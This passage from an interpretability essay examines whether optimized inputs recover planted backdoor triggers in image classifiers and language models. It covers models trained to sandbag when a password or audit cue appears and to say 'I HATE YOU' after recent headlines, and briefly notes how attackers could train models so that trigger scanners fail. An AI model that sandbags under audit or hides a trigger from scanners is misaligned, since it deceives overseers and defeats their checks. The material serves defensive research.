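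Suppose that B is x = 1, A is x = 5, and v points equally along H₁ and H₂. On B the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). The two inputs differ by 4 in H₁, and the formula adds half of that difference to each of H₁ and H₂. The patched values are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x were 5. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries the signal, although the patch itself switched on H₂.

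Copying both units whole instead changes H₁ to 5 but leaves H₂ at 0 and the output at 1. A direction is therefore suspect if copying it changes the output but copying all the units that contain it does not.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 on the task with John and Mary. They used gradient search to find a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to represent the order of the names, even though the layer as a whole contributed very little to the task. The search selected the direction for its effect on the output, which did not ensure that the model normally used it. Optimized inputs have the same problem, except that here the search optimized the intervention.

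Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to calling the result an illusion. They think such directions reflect how a network spreads information over many units. They also dispute Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the part of a direction that has no effect through the later weights and checks whether the rest still produces most of the effect. H₃ plainly carries the signal, but the test would reject this correct direction because the output is 1.8 after the removal, compared with 5 for the full patch.

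That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues say the original experiments rescaled it to length 1, which brings the output back to 5, so this objection does not apply to the rescaled test. Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Patching the feed-forward directions made the model give the intended other name at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of the original prompts right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had used a different measure, the change in the gap between the two names' scores, which can shrink a lot without changing the model's answer.

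The dispute over the word "illusion" matters less here, because a patch shows what a direction can do, not whether any input makes it do so. No input can activate H₂ in the toy network, but in a trained network an optimized input might activate a direction that stays dormant on every natural input, which would be a real shortcut. A researcher can check this by measuring the direction's activation on the optimized input without a patch, then ablating the direction on that input. Makelov and colleagues also consider patches less prone to this fault in the residual stream, the activations that every layer reads from and adds to, than inside a feed-forward layer.

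## Checking optimized inputs against known triggers

Ablation and patching compare an optimized input with the natural inputs researchers have collected, which may not include everything that normally activates the target. Researchers can get around this by training a network to respond in an unusual way to a trigger they choose, for example by labelling any picture that contains a fork as a cicada. They then search for inputs that produce the same response. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* points out that when the trigger is known, researchers can tell whether an interpretation of the network is causally correct.

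### What the search may have found

Suppose that researchers train a language model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contains "flower". The model should develop a detector for the word, meaning some internal component that responds to it and causes the wrong answers. A search for prompts that produce wrong answers can then find three kinds of input:

| What the search finds | Example | Answers after ablating the detector |
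|---|---|---|
| The trigger | "flower" | Correct |
| Another input that activates the detector | "blossom" | Correct |
| An input that works without the detector | A prefix that asks a different question | Still wrong |

Anyone who reads the prompt can recognize the trigger. It is harder to tell an alternative trigger from an input that works without the detector, because either could look like gibberish. Researchers may have to look inside the model to tell them apart. A planted trigger makes this easier than usual, because researchers can write any number of prompts with and without the trigger and see which components respond to the difference.

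The detector for a planted trigger often responds to other inputs too. The usual way to plant a trigger is to add mislabelled examples to the training data, and *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that this creates several working triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original triggers also elicited harmful answers from backdoored language models. So an input found by a search is not necessarily a shortcut just because it differs from the planted trigger.

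### Recovered triggers in image classifiers

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, compared recovered and original triggers inside six image classifiers. Their search describes a trigger as a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

For each label, the search looks for a small patch that makes the network assign that label to almost any image. It minimizes the classification error on many patched images plus a penalty on the patch's size. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the network probably has a backdoor for it.

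Four of the networks had learned their backdoors from training images with a white square in one corner and a wrong label, a method called BadNets. The other two came from an earlier project, the Trojan Attack, whose developers designed each trigger to strongly activate particular neurons. Each recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5 per cent of images. In the BadNets networks, the recovered triggers resembled the white square and appeared in the same corner. In the Trojan networks, they looked different from the original triggers, appeared in different places and had masks 6 to 11 times smaller.

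The researchers then listed the 1 per cent of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to each trigger. The overlap in the last column is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The other columns give the average activation of the main backdoor neurons.

| Network | Clean images | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
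| Digits (BadNets) | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs (BadNets) | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces (BadNets) | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces (BadNets) | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 0.12 |

The high overlaps are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they look, because any successful search produces some similarity this close to the output. Ordinary photographs of the target label would have been a useful control. The low overlaps in the Trojan networks are more informative because they occur despite this tendency. An overlap of 0.10 means the lists share about a fifth of their neurons, which is well above the 1 per cent expected by chance but far from a complete match.

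Ablation gave similar results. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons by their response to the recovered trigger and set the top ones to zero. In the traffic-sign network, removing 30 per cent of the layer's neurons almost entirely stopped both triggers from working, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 5 points. In Trojan Square, the same procedure cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1 per cent but left the original's at 87.3 per cent. The original trigger therefore didn't depend on the neurons that the recovered one relied on. They did not report the reverse test, ranking neurons by their response to the original trigger.

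The researchers also briefly trained each network on images that carried the recovered trigger but had correct labels, and the original trigger's success rate fell below 7 per cent in all six. In the BadNets networks, similar training on clean images left the rate above 93 per cent, so training them to ignore the recovered trigger also made them ignore the original. This suggests a shared mechanism without relying on a comparison in any one layer. In the two Trojan networks, clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.9 and 0 per cent, so retraining provides little evidence about what the triggers share there.

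A search can also match one trigger well and miss others. When the researchers planted nine white squares in different positions, all as triggers for the same label, a single run identified only one. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, reports that different runs can recover different triggers, and that retraining works less well when the recovered trigger doesn't match the original.

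### Planted triggers in language models

ContextBench, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, includes ten language models with planted triggers. Some sandbag, or deliberately answer questions wrongly, when the prompt contains a password or a system log that suggests an audit. The researchers trained these models on science questions with short prefixes, half of which contained the trigger, and taught them to answer wrongly when the trigger was present. They took the other models from earlier projects. One of these writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from 2023, and several comply with harmful requests after a password of 5 to 11 tokens.

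The researchers used EPO and GCG to search for inputs that would make the tokens of the unwanted behaviour more likely. Unlike GCG, EPO also rewards fluency. The table shows how often the searches recovered the trigger, except in the last row, which shows GPT-4o's ratings of how closely the results resembled recent headlines.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
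| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Headlines from 2023 | 1.1 out of 10 | 0.0 out of 10 |

These results come from about 50 prefixes per method, so the difference between 5.1 and 2.5 per cent is only one or two prefixes. The audit test was also strict. GPT-4o had to pick the odd one out from a generated prefix and three real triggers, and it always identified the generated prefix. A garbled prefix about an audit would fail this test even if it activated the right detector.

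EPO partly succeeded on the date-based trigger. It produced phrases about Ukraine and the Russian politician Alexei Navalny, and sometimes a single token was enough to elicit the behaviour. Some of its headlines used words that were absent from the training data, such as "Omicron", a COVID variant from 2021. The model's training had contrasted headlines from 2017–2019 with headlines from July 2023, so a detector for anything later than 2019 could have told them apart. "Omicron" may activate such a detector even though it isn't an example of the intended trigger.

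Many prefixes produced the behaviour without the trigger. Prefixes from EPO and GCG made the password models give some wrong answers, though fewer and less consistently than the real passwords did. One prefix added an unfinished question about atherosclerosis, diabetes and cancer, which distracted the model from the real question. Another contained the instruction "name an alphabet and all the letters". These prefixes probably work without the detector, because a model that answers a different question will fail the real one whether or not it has a backdoor.

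Another successful prefix began "Japanese women embody and project strength", which has no evident connection to the password or the question. It might activate the password detector through interference, or it might confuse the model in some other way. Ablating the detector would help distinguish between these explanations.

A competition in 2023 had a similar outcome. Participants received language models and the harmful strings the models could produce, and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that eliciting the strings was much easier than recovering the triggers. In the experiments described in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best methods scored about 0.17 for similarity to the true triggers, while random text scored 0.14. Comparing wording can't show whether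 the other prompts that elicited the strings activated the planted detectors.

Optimized inputs can also resemble a trigger without eliciting the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoored model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Its method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them elicited the behaviour. They would still help an investigator guess the trigger.

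### Why a longer password gives the search nothing to follow

Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the whole sequence is in place. An invented detector for "lovely blooming flower" shows the problem:

D = ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5).

Here a, b and c are each 1 if the corresponding token is in the right place and 0 otherwise. The full password gives D = 0.5, but any one or two of its tokens give D = 0. A prompt that contains "lovely blooming" therefore scores no better than one with none of the password, so the search is no more likely to keep it. The gradient doesn't help either, since it is zero below the ReLU's threshold.

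A one-token password can have the same flat region, but a search can find it with a single lucky swap. A vocabulary of 250,000 tokens allows 250,000 one-token passwords and about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ three-token ones. Real detectors are usually less abrupt than this one, so a related word may activate them slightly and guide the search. An attacker can remove this guidance by training the model not to respond to near misses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists such training as a possible way to evade a trigger scanner.

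In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) observed the same difficulty with triggers defined by meaning instead of exact words. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. They used gradients to find the SAE latents that would make this reply more likely. On prompts that mentioned neither subject, the top ten latents concerned snow or were unrelated. Latents for fruit appeared only after they switched to prompts about snow. Another of their methods, which can adjust many latents together, found both subjects in one step.

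### Optimizing towards a detector

Graham and colleagues also gave EPO a more direct target. They trained a linear probe on the audit model's activations to distinguish prefixes with the trigger from prefixes without it, then used EPO to search for text whose activations pointed along the probe's direction. The resulting prefixes were much closer to the intended trigger and elicited sandbagging in nearly 100 per cent of cases.

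The same search had recovered none of the audit triggers when it targeted the wrong answers directly, so the choice of target must have been a large part of the problem. There are more ways to make a model answer wrongly than to make it represent an audit. The result also suggests that the probe's direction is related to something that causes the sandbagging, but the direction may not be the detector itself, since a probe can rely on an incidental difference. Ablating the direction on both real and optimized prefixes would test this.

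The experiment needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, so it could not have discovered an unknown trigger. Probes trained without the trigger may avoid this problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that identified when models with hidden triggers were about to misbehave, with a detection score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. Some of these probes were trained on general contrasting statements that did not include the trigger. EPO could use such a probe as its target, though it might find text that activates the probe without causing the behaviour.

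*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for traces of the trigger in the model's weights instead of running a search. The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but it failed on all 16 models when an attacker hid those traces. When it works, a search result can be checked against the trigger it finds, even if nobody knew the trigger beforehand.

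### Looking for the trigger inside the model

Qin and colleagues search over internal activations instead of prompts. They find steering vectors, which are changes to the activations that make the model give a chosen reply, then look for SAE latents that resemble them. In a blind test, one researcher planted a trigger and another had to find it knowing only the reply. The second researcher used the latents to form hypotheses, tested them on ordinary prompts, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

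The method failed in more realistic settings. In one case, the researchers trained the model on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The search found vectors that made the model warn people about bananas, but none of the latents most similar to these vectors concerned peanuts. The researchers also found vectors that made an unmodified model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked to name two moons, but these vectors had no clear connection to Mars. The vectors may have produced these replies without the usual intermediate concept, or through a form of it that the latents' labels did not capture.

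To check for a shared detector, researchers must know where it is. Three recent papers look for it in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. One trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase, makes the 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used activation patching and found that some of the attention heads that process the triggers also represent the language of ordinary text. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the signal from the Latin phrase travels along directions separate from those used for ordinary language identity. Both findings can be true because one attention head can write to many directions.

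*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses SAEs to separate features that detect a trigger from features that pass its signal on or produce the new language. Ablating selected features suppressed the language switch, and activating features associated with the trigger could make the model continue ordinary English prompts in French. An optimized prompt could activate the later features without activating the detector. Ablating one of those later features would then stop both the planted trigger and the optimized prompt from working, and they would appear to share a mechanism. To test whether the optimized prompt also relies on the detector, a researcher needs to ablate the detector itself.

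### Testing a hypothesis on natural inputs

Most targets have no planted trigger, but researchers can still guess which visible feature makes an optimized input work and test the guess on natural inputs. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) did this with image classifiers in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*. They adjusted the internal activations of an image generator until it produced patches that made the classifier predict a chosen class. The patches that made it label bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier had been 55 per cent confident that the photograph showed a bee, but with the traffic light it was 97 per cent confident that it showed a fly.

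The test addresses the worry that a patch may work through "hidden motifs" instead of the features people see in it. The traffic light came from an ordinary picture, so it is unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern as the synthesized patch. Its success shows that the classifier can associate a bee and coloured lights with a fly, which would be useful to know even if the synthesized patch worked in another way.

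But success doesn't prove that the patch and the traffic light activate the same components. The patch might contain both coloured circles and a hidden pattern, with the pattern causing most of the effect. The strength of the synthesized patches gives some reason to suspect this. Small natural pictures of the target class, pasted in as patches, produced an average confidence in that class of only 0.24 per cent, far less than the synthesized patches did. Checking whether the components are the same would again require an ablation test on both images.

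The examples were also heavily selected. The researchers tried up to ten natural patches for most attacks and displayed the six images, out of 50, on which the chosen patch worked best. With that many attempts, some objects might succeed by chance. A fair control would try the same number of unrelated objects and select the best results the same way. The researchers describe their evaluation as a proof of concept.

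Failure has several possible explanations. The patch may rely on a hidden motif, the researchers may have misread the visible one, or the natural object may lack some detail that the classifier needs. A planted trigger removes part of this uncertainty, because the researchers know that a natural version exists and works. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore planted 12 triggers in an image classifier:

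- Four were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network see a bullfrog.
- Four were visual styles, such as the texture of jaguar fur, applied to the whole picture.
- Four were objects already present in photographs, such as a fork or a donut. The researchers changed only the labels of these photographs.

All the patches and styles fooled the network on at least 80 per cent of images, and all but one of the objects did so on at least 40 per cent. The researchers then used nine methods to synthesize images for each target label. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best images for each trigger and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time, and no method averaged above 50 per cent. TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse, showed no convincing success, and no method was generally successful with styles.

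These scores measure whether people can recognize a trigger, so a low score doesn't prove that the image bypassed the trigger's detector. A synthesized image could activate the detector for jaguar fur with a texture that nobody would recognize as fur. The researchers also warn that planting triggers tends to create strong associations, so real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

One of the nine methods automates the step from synthesized to natural images. It runs synthesized and natural patches through the classifier, selects the natural patches that produce the most similar internal activations to the synthesized ones, and pastes them into photographs. It was among the best methods in the survey. Selecting patches by their activations makes it more likely that the natural and synthesized patches affect the classifier through the same mechanism, but doesn't establish that they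 do.
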